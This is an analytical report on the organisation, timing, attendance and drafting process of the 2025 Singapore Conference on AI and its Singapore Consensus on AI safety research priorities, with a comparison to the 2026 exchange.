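# The 2025 Singapore Conference on AI: How the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety Was Organised and Who Attended

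## Why Singapore hosted the meeting, and why during ICLR

The 2025 Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), subtitled "International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety", was a one-day meeting on AI safety research. Singapore's government held it on Saturday 26 April 2025. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency for the digital economy and the media, organised it with the support of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments came, according to the organisers' own account, Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. They discussed a draft list of research priorities, which appeared on 8 May as the Singapore Consensus. A second exchange, IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, followed a year later.

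At the meeting, AI safety research meant technical work on making AI systems trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three areas: estimating how likely and how severe harms are, building systems that meet a specification and checking that they do, and monitoring systems after release so that people can intervene. It leaves out research on AI policy and focuses mainly on general-purpose AI, including chatbots and "agents" that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

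Many governments have set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced systems and studies their risks. Singapore's is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which took on the role on 22 May 2024, according to the university's announcement, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA is the government agency responsible for the institute. According to the institute's *About Us* page, IMDA handles baseline policy and dealings with other countries' institutes, so hosting foreign safety researchers was close to its ordinary work.

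### From twelve questions to one subject

The first SCAI, on 4–6 December 2023, had a much broader scope than the 2025 meeting. MDDI, then called the Ministry of Communications and Information, ran it with the Smart Nation Group, part of the Prime Minister's Office, and the Topos Institute, a research organisation. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge, acknowledged in her welcome that AI conferences were "a dime a dozen" (Teo (2023), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference*). Singapore wanted to use its own conference to learn to ask the right questions.

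The organisers wanted people to agree on the important issues before anyone proposed solutions. There were 42 delegates, from 16 countries. Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024) describes three days of discussion and indicative votes that cut 170 candidate questions to 12. For each of the 12, the delegates wrote out the assumptions behind it, an exact wording with a case for its importance, and some indicators of progress. They produced a 74-page report from scratch.

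The closing press release, *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2023), lists the 12 "SCAI Questions". Four are close to what the 2025 meeting would call safety research: how to make AI reliable, how to elicit and implement the values it should follow, how to mitigate catastrophic risks and present harms, and how to evaluate safety. The other eight concern data sharing, regulation, scientific discovery, AI modelled on natural intelligence, fair competition, education, disinformation and the adoption of AI for social good. *The SCAI Questions* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2023) notes that the questions do not necessarily represent the views of individual participants or of the organisers.

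Singapore also used the conference to launch its National AI Strategy 2.0, which Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, presented at a dinner for the event at the National Gallery. Teo later said that the 12 questions had informed the country's research priorities and affirmed its governance priorities. Four members of the United Nations' advisory body on AI attended the conference and drew on the report at that body's first in-person meeting in New York the same week.

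By 2025 the organisers had kept the safety questions and dropped most of the others. The event had more than twice as many people as before and lasted a third as long. A group of that size could hardly have written a report from scratch in a day, but a committee of academics had already prepared a draft.

That draft had a second starting point, the International AI Safety Report. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. It was chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, backed by thirty-three governments, and published by the British government early in 2025. Song and colleagues took from it their definition of general-purpose AI and their "defence-in-depth" model, which uses several layers of protection in case one fails. The Singapore meeting was meant to identify research that might reduce the risks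 the report had set out.

### Paris, and the reasons Singapore gave

The Singapore meeting also came some ten weeks after the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. Earlier summits in Britain (November 2023) and Seoul (May 2024) had centred on safety. Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a deliberate turn from safety to "action", meaning adoption and investment. It also reports that the Paris summit had over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped attendance at 100 people.

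Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the Paris AI summit's closing declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, for largely different reasons. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* for Deutsche Welle, reported a British government spokesman's complaint that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. According to CSIS, the Americans also disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

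Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped to plan the Singapore meeting, told Euronews that the Paris summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore's government had been clever to show that agreement existed. In the same article, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, Davies adds that Singapore acted instead of waiting for the next summit, in India in 2026.

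Tegmark seems about half right on Paris. Britain's refusal to sign was not a rejection of safety, and CSIS found that the subject was still actively discussed at the side events, where Bengio was a constant presence. But the official documents had almost dropped it, and the American objection to regulation was a real disagreement. A list of research priorities avoids that disagreement because it doesn't require any government to regulate. Song and colleagues rely on this when they write of "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing. They draw a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but still collaborate on safety information.

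Singapore's government may not have had the Paris summit in mind. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (Teo, 2025), Teo mentioned the summit only once, as the occasion on which the International AI Safety Report was launched, and did not mention the dispute over the summit's declaration. She argued that Singapore, as a small country, may not design the most advanced chips or originate the most sophisticated models, but could choose to contribute. She said it gave governance as much priority as adoption, and cited a record going back to a national governance framework in 2019.

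She then explained why the meeting focused on research. Singapore holds high standards in aviation, healthcare and financial regulation, where the science is mature, but the science of AI safety is still young. AI systems had advanced since the first SCAI. They could plan and delegate complex tasks, and running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost over 99% less than in late 2022. Teo also complained that important research often fails to reach policymakers. She hoped the day would serve as a bridge to a round table of digital ministers that Singapore was to host a month later. The scientists were probably meant to supply the priorities and the ministers to take up the policy, which would explain why she linked the two events even though the document excludes policy research.

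Other sources show Singapore's national interest more plainly. In her 2023 speech, Teo called AI a technology that no country can stop at its borders, and linked SCAI to Singapore's long record of work on cross-border problems, such as on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. IMDA officials gave a regional reason in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay for the OECD's AI policy site. They argued that upstream research should take account of Southeast Asia's needs, and noted that Singapore chairs the AI governance working group of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

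In April 2025 Teo mentioned Singapore's work with the US on aligning approaches to governance and its 2024 dialogue with China, which had covered AI safety. She did not remark on having worked with both countries or present Singapore as neutral ground between them.

### The week of 23–30 April

The meeting took place on a Saturday in late April because of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading annual conference on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots and image generators. ICLR met at the Singapore EXPO centre from 24 to 28 April, according to its *The Thirteenth International Conference on Learning Representations*. Teo said she believed it was the conference's first time in Asia, and the list of earlier host cities in ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) supports this.

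Teo's attendance figure of about 8,500 was too low. The fact sheet lists 11,039 participants, 10,435 of them in person, compared with 6,533 in Vienna the year before. Teo spoke with two days of the conference left and may have had an earlier estimate. The breakdown by country matters more here. More than a third of the participants came from the United States (2,172) or mainland China (1,946).

The government held a Singapore AI Research Week around ICLR, with a loose programme of talks and workshops across the city. The timetable below combines the conference's calendar with the listing in Smart Nation Singapore's *Singapore AI Research Week 2025* (2025), and adds FAR.AI's Wednesday workshop, which the listing omits.

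| Date | ICLR | Elsewhere in the city (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 23 April | – | FAR.AI's Singapore Alignment Workshop; Large Model Safety Workshop; university events |
| Thu 24 April | Main conference, first day | Talks on online safety and drug discovery; an OpenAI session on training language models |
| Fri 25 April | Main conference, second day | Research day at the Singapore University of Technology and Design |
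| Sat 26 April | Main conference, last day | SCAI, 09:00–18:00 |
| Sun 27 April | Workshops | Public lecture by Yann LeCun of Meta |
| Mon 28 April | Workshops | Evening talk on efficient generative AI |
| Tue 29 – Wed 30 April | – | Robotics workshop; developer day; prizes for the national AI olympiad |

The listing gives a location for every event except SCAI, which has a dash in that column.

The timing meant that researchers already in Singapore for other events needed only one more day to attend SCAI, and Wednesday's alignment workshop is the best example. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, brought together over 150 researchers for more than 40 presentations, and Bengio gave the opening keynote. FAR.AI's *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) names at least nine speakers who are also listed as contributors to the Singapore Consensus, including Bengio, Zico Kolter of Carnegie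 Mellon University, Johannes Heidecke and Adam Kalai of OpenAI, and Martín Soto of the British government's institute. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to plan SCAI, was also in the city that week and gave an invited talk at ICLR on the Friday.

SCAI's date was probably chosen because scientists would already be in Singapore for ICLR, but this is an inference, as no organiser says so outright. Teo came close when she said that, with ICLR in town, it "made sense" to organise the Research Week as well, and thanked her audience for being part of it. Singapore was also to hold a general election exactly seven days after the meeting, as Teo noted at the start of her speech, and a government free to pick any date for an international conference would probably not have picked the last week of a campaign.

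Anyone who attended SCAI for the whole day missed nearly all of that Saturday's ICLR sessions. Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) runs from nine in the morning to six in the evening. ICLR's calendar for the same day lists invited talks at nine and at two, with oral presentations and posters in both the morning and the afternoon. One of the morning talks, at 10:54, was on a paper that Song had co-written, and it took place during SCAI's first working session.

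Safety researchers who attended SCAI on the Saturday missed less of ICLR's relevant programme than they would have on the Sunday or Monday. Sui, Alquier and colleagues had scheduled ICLR's 40 workshops for those two days (*Workshops at ICLR 2025*), including sessions on trust in language models, verification, and alignment between humans and AI. ICLR's run of talks on language model safety was on Thursday morning, so it did not overlap with SCAI either.

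A meeting that recruits from a machine-learning conference can easily find machine-learning researchers, but has more difficulty finding lawyers, social scientists and officials from poorer countries. This may have been a less visible drawback of meeting during ICLR, though the organisers may have seen it as an advantage for a document confined to technical research.

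## Who planned the meeting and who attended

An Expert Planning Committee of eight academics planned the 2025 meeting. In her opening remarks, Teo named each of them and thanked them for their "intellectual rigour in shaping our programme". They also designed the first draft of the Singapore Consensus, which gave them more influence over the result than a programme committee usually has.

### The Expert Planning Committee

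The committee's eight members came from five institutions in four countries. Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj were from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Stuart Russell and Dawn Song were from the University of California, Berkeley, and Max Tegmark was from MIT. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin were from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong was from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. No member was from a British institution, although the British government had held the first AI safety summit and published the report on which the meeting built.

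Bengio had chaired that report. He was also appointed to a scientific advisory board of the United Nations in 2023, according to the organisers' biography, Singapore Conference on AI's *Yoshua BENGIO* (2025). Maharaj is a machine-learning researcher. Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and has long worked on how to build machines that serve human preferences. Song's field is computer security. Ong works on the mathematics of programs, including methods for proving that a program behaves as intended, which is close to what the Singapore Consensus calls verification.

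Xue is a scholar of public policy, an unusual choice for a committee whose document leaves out policy research. He has some technical background, as his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon was in engineering and public policy, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Lan XUE* (2025). But his standing in Beijing probably mattered more to the organisers. He directs China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue*. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

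The document lists all eight under universities or academic institutes, but some also had experience in business or campaigning. Zhang is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In July 2024 he and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, publicly urged China to set up its own AI safety institute, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

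Tegmark may have had a larger part in the meeting than his place on the committee suggests. Will Knight wrote in WIRED in May 2025 that Tegmark had helped convene it. Davies called him only a contributor to the report, and Teo thanked him on the same terms as the other seven. These accounts are compatible, since someone who shaped the programme and persuaded colleagues to come would have helped convene the meeting, even though IMDA organised it. It is unclear from the published material whether the idea was his or the government's.

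The 2026 exchange gives only weak evidence about how the 2025 one was organised. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists Tegmark under the Future of Life Institute instead of MIT, and lists one of the institute's staff as a writing coordinator and another in the secretariat. All eight members of the 2025 committee returned in 2026, on a steering committee of 14. The six newcomers included an IMDA official and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so the all-academic committee was a choice made for the first exchange, not a fixed rule.

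### How many people came, and from where

Before the event, the Singapore Conference on AI's page *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety* announced "50 of the best global minds" from academia, industry and government. Afterwards, the organisers reported more than 100 participants. The earlier figure may have left out local researchers and officials, or the invitation list may have grown.

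Four public numbers now describe the attendance, and each counts something different:

- "More than 100" participants is the organisers' round figure for the people at the event. IMDA's officials repeat it in *Strengthening global AI Safety* and add that they came from 11 countries.
- The participant page of Singapore Conference on AI (2025) has 29 entries, each with a name and a post.
- The Singapore Consensus has about 113 names in its list of contributors, including the planning committee and the people who coordinated the writing.
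- The preprint of the same document has 88 authors. Authorship normally requires a person's consent, which may explain why some 25 contributors are missing from it.

The participant page is much shorter than the list of contributors, but not everyone on it is a listed contributor. Joey Zhou, a computer scientist at A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, has an entry on the participant page, Singapore Conference on AI's *Joey ZHOU* (2025), but is not on the list of contributors. He may have cancelled, or he may have attended without contributing to the document or without wanting his name on it.

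The website's labels may explain why the page has only 29 entries. The site labels Zhou a "Participant" and Song a member of the "Programme Committee". Elsewhere, it lists staff of Meta and of the British and Japanese safety institutes under the label "Contributor", the term that the Singapore Consensus uses. The page therefore probably covers only some of the attendees, and neither it nor the list of contributors is an attendance record.

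*DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from an attendee's employer, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), gave a lower figure of "nearly one hundred" people from "over a dozen countries". It also gave the dates as 26 to 27 April, although the official programme covers only 26 April. The notice is useful mainly for naming nine countries: Singapore, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, China, Japan and South Korea.

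Adding Canada, where two of the planners worked, brings the total to ten. The eleventh could be the European Union, since Davies wrote of "11 countries, including the US, China, and the EU" and the contributors include someone from the EU's AI Office. This count is inferred, however, and does not fit CISS's figure of "over a dozen".

Attendees' affiliations can be matched to countries in more than one way. A researcher at Google DeepMind could count towards Britain, where the company has its headquarters, or the United States, where its owner is based. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has its office in Paris but belongs to no single state. It is also unclear whether the organisers went by employer, place of work or nationality, which often differ for academics.

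### Companies, safety institutes and the rest

The table divides the contributors by type of organisation. It counts each person once, by the affiliation given in the document, and gives the planning committee its own row. Frontier companies are only those that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The row for safety institutes includes equivalent government offices with other names, but not the universities and laboratories that make up China's institute.

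| Type of body | People | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Planning Committee | 8 | United States 3, Canada 2, China 2, Singapore 1 |
| Frontier companies | 11 | Google DeepMind 4, OpenAI 2, Microsoft 2, Anthropic 1, Meta 1, xAI 1 |
| AI safety institutes and equivalent offices | 10 | Britain 3, Japan 2, South Korea 2, Singapore 1, France 1, EU AI Office 1 |
| All others | about 84 | Other universities and laboratories, Singapore agencies, civil society, smaller companies, the OECD |
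| **Total** | **about 113** | |

Frontier companies supplied about a tenth of the names, and safety institutes slightly less. Most of the people who worked on the document came from elsewhere, a large share of them from universities. Press accounts gave the companies more prominence than this share. Davies, for example, began her description of the attendance with OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

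The companies also sent people in different roles. OpenAI's two contributors, Johannes Heidecke and Adam Kalai, are researchers who had spoken at the alignment workshop earlier in the week. Meta's contributor was a product policy manager for generative AI, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Elizabeth HILBERT* (2025). A policy manager can judge whether her company would find a research agenda reasonable, but is less likely than a researcher to know which of the agenda's problems are close to being solved.

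At least some of the ten contributors from the institutes worked on reports, standards and coordination as well as, or instead of, testing models. Freya Hempleman was international lead in the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which the British institute housed (Singapore Conference on AI, *Freya HEMPLEMAN*, 2025). Tammy Masterson was the same institute's head of best practices (Singapore Conference on AI, *Tammy MASTERSON*, 2025). Hiromu Kitamura was principal expert for technical management at Japan's institute (Singapore Conference on AI, *Hiromu KITAMURA*, 2025).

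Much of the large remaining group was local. The participant page lists Anthony Tung and Bryan Low of the National University of Singapore, Djordje Zikelic of Singapore Management University, and Cheston Tan of A*STAR. It also lists Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, Fazl Barez of Oxford, and Benjamin Prud'homme, who led policy and safety at Mila. The industry participants did not come only from the developers of the largest models, since the page also includes Hongjiang Zhang, chairman of the company WIZ.AI.

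### Did the American and Chinese institutes attend?

According to two accounts published soon after the meeting, both institutes attended. WIRED listed the United States and China among the countries whose safety institutes had experts at the event. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, reported the "participation of every government AI safety institute" and named the American and Chinese institutes. Their attendance mattered to the newsletter's argument that Singapore could help negotiate agreements between the two powers.

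The list of contributors does not support the claim about every institute. The international network of safety institutes had ten members when it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. This membership list comes from DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Only six of the ten appear in the table's row for institutes. India, which Singer and colleagues count among the countries with an institute, is also missing from that row.

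Nobody on the list comes from the American institute, but the list only records who contributed to a document, and an American official could well have attended and asked to be left off. Singer and colleagues wrote that June that the institute's future was uncertain after a change of name, and that the administration stressed the opportunities of AI over its dangers. The 2026 list has nobody under the American institute either. The institute's attendance in 2025 is best treated as possible but unconfirmed, because the newsletter does not name a representative and may have relied on the same information as WIRED.

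China's institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was founded in February 2025 as a coalition of existing bodies. DigiChina lists eight: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, two state-linked research centres for information technology and industry, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. According to Singer and colleagues, its main job is to represent China abroad, and it showed few signs of testing models itself as the British and American institutes do.

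By that standard, people from the Chinese institute clearly attended. Xue, a member of the planning committee, had been announced as a speaker at its launch in Paris ten weeks earlier. Dong Ting of CISS, another part of Tsinghua, sat on the panel on risk assessment. But neither appears at the Singapore meeting under the association's name. Working at a member university does not make someone the association's delegate, and most Tsinghua professors have nothing to do with the association.

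Yi Zeng's affiliations may have added to the confusion, because one of his titles sounds like that of the head of a national safety institute. Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) lists him as a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. DigiChina notes that the Beijing institute is not one of the association's eight members. Zeng is connected to the association through his other post, at the academy's Institute of Automation.

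The newsletter was therefore loosely right about China. The ambiguity is partly China's own choice, since a coalition can take part in a meeting through any of its members without the government sending anyone. Similarly, in San Francisco, individual Chinese experts joined some sessions while China remained outside the network. In 2026, too, people from at least four of the eight member bodies contributed to the new document, but none did so under the association's name.

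### Who was missing

The most serious gap in the 2025 list of contributors is that it includes no Chinese commercial developer of frontier models, while all six frontier companies on it belong to American groups. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January, and Singer and colleagues took it as confirmation that China's most advanced AI was now globally competitive. Zhang had previously worked at Baidu, but this did not make up for the absence of current staff who could describe how a Chinese company tests its models. The meeting brought Chinese academics together with American academics and companies, but it was not an exchange between the two countries' industries.

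Chinese companies have taken part in other such meetings. Zhipu AI signed the voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and contributors to the second Singapore exchange included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Their absence in 2025 may have been due to the late expansion of the guest list, the choice of planners or the companies' lack of interest, but the lists alone cannot show which.

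Most of the Global South was missing as well. None of the countries in the reconstruction above is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and Singapore is the only one in Southeast Asia. Kenya was a founding member of the institutes' network, but the table's row for institutes includes nobody from Kenya. The absence of other Southeast Asian countries contrasts with IMDA's concern for the region's needs. That concern had led Singapore to organise a challenge in which experts from countries including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam tested AI models for regional languages and values.

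The organisers can fairly defend leaving some regions unrepresented. They wanted a small technical meeting, and the people who build and test the most capable models work in a handful of countries. A meeting with participants from every region would have resembled the Paris summit, and the participants would have found it harder to go through a long technical draft in a day.

That defence is stronger for some parts of the agenda than for others. The choice of attendees has little effect on methods for proving that a program meets its specification, but it does affect decisions about which harms to measure and in which languages, which are also technical questions. A document with "global" in its title needed more people who knew how AI systems fail outside rich countries. The 2026 exchange brought in India's IT ministry and the UN Development Programme, but its contributors still came from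 only 13 countries.

### What a contributor's name commits anyone to

The contributors took part in their individual capacities. The document lists their employers to identify them, not to show that those employers endorsed the priorities, promised to fund them or agreed to share any results. For example, Heidecke and Kalai did not commit OpenAI to anything by contributing, and a product policy manager at Meta was unlikely to have had the authority to commit the company.

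Some reporting made this less clear. Davies wrote that "representatives" of the companies and "leaders from 11 countries" had attended, which makes the meeting sound like a summit. Tegmark told her that the companies had "sent people" who wanted to share their safety concerns. Employers probably knew their staff were attending and approved, which suggests some goodwill. But it is weak evidence of what a company would do when safety research competes with a product launch for staff and computing power.

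The distinction matters even more for governments. Davies quotes Xue as calling the document "a promising sign that the global community is coming together". Xue advises China's leadership, but he came to Singapore as a professor, so his support does not establish Beijing's. Singer and colleagues found even the Chinese institute's relationship with the government unclear. The distinction is easily lost, as on the Euronews page, where a highlighted quotation about what rival governments want is attributed to Xue, although the same words are attributed to Tegmark in the article itself.

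## How the day was run and how the discussion became a document

According to Song and colleagues, the planning committee designed a consultation draft, which all participants received before they arrived. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and other recent research agendas, so the draft mostly gathered proposals that researchers had already published. This helps explain why the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #54* found that the finished document "doesn't break new technical ground". The participants mainly had to decide whether the draft included the right proposals and described them correctly.

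The organisers had also chosen the title before the meeting. The conference website's index for the event, SCAI (2025), is dated 24 April, two days before the meeting, and already listed the Singapore Consensus and invited readers to explore the "conclusions drawn" from the exchange. The site's undated page for the document, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gives the aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" on important areas of research.

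Hosts often name the product of a conference in advance, and a government that pays for a one-day event will want something to publish. But this title also presupposed that participants would reach a consensus. They could still change what the consensus contained, but it would have been awkward for them to conclude that there wasn't one. In her opening remarks, Teo said they were there to "co-create a roadmap", which makes the day sound more open than it was.

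### The planned programme

The table below shows the plan for the day, as the Singapore Conference on AI last updated it on 24 April. The table leaves out lunch and the two coffee breaks.

| Time | Planned item | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–09:00 | Registration and breakfast | 60 |
| 09:00–10:00 | Welcome remarks; keynote by Yoshua Bengio on the International AI Safety Report and upcoming research | 60 |
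| 10:30–12:00 | Session 1: developing safe and trustworthy AI systems | 90 |
| 13:00–14:00 | Breakouts on particular topics | 60 |
| 14:00–15:30 | Session 2: risk assessment | 90 |
| 16:00–17:00 | Session 3: controlling AI through monitoring and intervention | 60 |
| 17:00–18:00 | Summary of key takeaways and closing remarks | 60 |
| 18:00–20:00 | Networking drinks | 120 |

The notice from CISS, Dong Ting's employer, confirms much of this. Teo opened the conference, Bengio gave the keynote, and there were three main segments on the planned subjects. Dong sat on the risk assessment panel and joined a discussion of the conference report. The notice lists control before risk assessment, the reverse of the timetable. The organisers may have swapped the two sessions, or CISS may have listed them out of order. The notice does not include the panellists' arguments, and neither it nor the timetable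 lists the breakout topics.

The three sessions correspond to the three chapters of the published document, so the organisers had settled its main divisions before the discussion began. The programme started with development, but the document starts with risk assessment. IMDA's officials write in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that assessment informs later decisions about development and deployment, which is a good reason to put it first. It is unclear whether a participant suggested the change.

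Teo told the audience that they would discuss how to turn safety research into "real, effective policy", which she introduced as more important than the research questions themselves. No session in the timetable has policy in its title. A breakout group may have discussed it, but the organisers seem mostly to have left it for the ministers a month later.

### Three minutes each

The three sessions and the breakouts add up to 300 minutes. If 100 people had spoken in turn, each would have had three minutes, with no time for panels, introductions or replies. With the 50 people the organisers had first announced, each would have had six minutes. The session on risk assessment had a panel, so audience members would have had less than an equal share of its time.

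The time looks just as short when divided by subject. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists seven topics under risk assessment, from benchmarks to the loss of human control over AI systems. A 90-minute session allows just under 13 minutes for each. That is enough time to notice a missing topic or object to a badly worded one, but not to settle a dispute over how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

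Parallel groups give each participant more time to speak because several people can talk at once. In a single room, an hour shared among 100 people gives each of them 36 seconds. If the same people split into ten groups of ten (an invented number, since the programme gives none), each has six minutes. But most participants never hear what the other groups said, so someone has to report each group's points to the people revising the text.

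A hundred people can comment on a draft in writing at the same time, each on the pages they know best, and can propose exact wording. They can also check a point with colleagues first, which matters to people who work for a company or a government. Most of the detailed work on the document therefore probably happened in writing. The discussion in Singapore was better suited to finding out which objections several people shared and whether a compromise would satisfy them.

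The organisers also left a lot of time for informal conversation. Breakfast, the coffee breaks, lunch and the evening drinks came to 300 minutes, the same as the working sessions. This may have been useful at a meeting meant to bring together researchers from rival companies and countries, but there is no written record of these conversations by which to judge.

### Revising the text

Song and colleagues describe several rounds of updates in response to participants' written and in-person feedback. Five people coordinated the writing: Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper, and Vanessa Wilfred and Lee Wan Sie of IMDA. Only Tegmark also sat on the planning committee, so he was involved from the design of the first draft to the final version.

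Two of the coordinators came from IMDA, so the host government had a direct part in preparing a document that it presented as the work of scientists. This doesn't show that they influenced the choice of priorities, since the organising agency was the obvious candidate to collect comments from more than 100 people and chase late ones. The published account does not separate this administrative work from decisions about content, either for the IMDA staff or for the other three coordinators.

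The document came out 12 days after the meeting. That left the coordinators little time to restructure it and consult everyone again, so most of the text was probably close to final by 26 April. The published version does not mark the participants' changes, so only a comparison with the consultation draft could show how extensive they were.

The resulting document is about 40 pages long and is limited to technical research on risk assessment, development and control. The chapter on risk assessment covers audits and benchmarks, forecasts of AI's effects on society, secure facilities for outside evaluators, and metrology, the science of measurement. The chapter on control covers both the AI systems themselves and research on how society can adapt to disruption.

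### What "consensus" means here

The organisers' descriptions of the consensus differ in strength. SCAI refers to research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable". IMDA's officials put it more strongly, calling the document the "shared priorities" of over 100 experts. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that participants met to "identify and demonstrate consensus", which suggests that some consensus already existed and the meeting only had to make it visible.

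Agreeing that research is valuable is much easier than agreeing on priorities. An expert on verification can accept that better benchmarks would be useful and still think the next grant should go to verification. A funder could use a strict list of priorities to decide what to pay for first when money is limited. The document's contents page groups topics by kind of work and does not rank them. When participants disagreed about what mattered most, the coordinators could often have satisfied both sides by including both topics.

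The document's account of its process also does not mention a vote, a threshold for including a topic or a record of dissent, so readers cannot tell whether nearly everyone strongly supported a given item or half the participants were indifferent and let it pass. Singapore's 2023 conference was more transparent, as delegates held indicative votes to choose their 12 questions. In 2025 the organisers could have asked each participant to rate every topic on the same form as their written comments, and published the averages. This would have taken little extra work and made the document's title easier to defend.

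Song and colleagues say they designed the document to synthesise "points of broad consensus" among diverse researchers. "Broad" allows for dissent, so this is a more modest claim than the title suggests. Drafting by repeated comment is a reasonable way to find such points, because the coordinators can soften or drop whatever attracts serious objections. Nobody has to follow a research agenda, so a formal vote matters less here than it would for a standard or a treaty, which binds people who voted against it.

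People who disagreed strongly could also have kept their names off the document. The preprint has fewer authors than the document has contributors, but this is a poor measure of disagreement, since a contributor may be missing because an employer refused permission or because they did not answer an email. The choice of participants probably matters more, because someone who thinks research on losing control of AI is a waste of money is less likely to accept an invitation to spend a Saturday discussing it.

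The "consensus" is best understood as a list of research topics that a large and varied group of specialists considered worthwhile and were willing to support in public. It can help a funder judge whether a topic is respectable, but it does not extend to regulation. Tegmark told Davies he hoped governments would soon treat AI like biotechnology, with national safety standards and trials that a product must pass, but a contributor could agree with the whole document and still oppose that.

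### From publication to the ministers' table

IMDA (2025) issued a press release on Thursday 8 May, the date on the document's cover. The preprint followed almost seven weeks later, on 25 June, with the same cover date. It made the document easier for researchers to find and cite, but the ministers had already discussed the document by then.

Ministers and senior officials met on 28 May on Sentosa, a resort island in Singapore, during the annual Asia Tech x Singapore summit. The only public account of their closed-door discussion is the chair's summary, *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (Teo, 2025). It does not name the "18 countries and international organisations" they came from, and the phrase could mean 18 in all or 18 countries plus some organisations.

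Technical experts presented the three research areas to the ministers. According to Teo, the participants then "acknowledged" the Singapore Consensus as an important document for future conversations among governments, companies and researchers. A government can acknowledge a document without adopting it, funding any of the research or agreeing with every item. A chair's summary is the host's account of a discussion, and the other governments may not have approved its wording.

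Still, the round table took up some of the policy questions the document had left out. The officials discussed incident reporting, impact assessments and training for countries with less expertise. They called for joint research by industry and universities, with government funding and incentives for companies to develop AI safely. They also discussed small states, which have fewer resources for AI safety and could fall further behind. The summary gives no sums of money, deadlines or names of countries that offered to act first.

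### The second exchange, May 2026

The Singapore Consensus was meant to be a "living document", open to further comment, and the organisers returned to it a year later. IMDA held the second International Scientific Exchange at a hotel on Sentosa, with no link to ICLR. The table compares the two exchanges.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One day | Two or three days, depending on the source |
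| Committee | 8 academics | 14 people, including an IMDA official and the head of an industry body |
| Writing | 5 coordinators | 7 coordinators, including 3 lead writers |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Time to publication | 12 days | At least six weeks |
| Research areas | 3 | 4 |

The sources disagree about the dates. IMDA gives 17 to 19 May, while Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give 18 and 19 May in the new edition of the document. Both may be right, as there may have been a smaller event on the 17th. The minister's speech on 18 May, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026), was for the "Main Conference", according to its title. IMDA's page also wrongly places the first exchange in May 2025, probably because the document came out that month.

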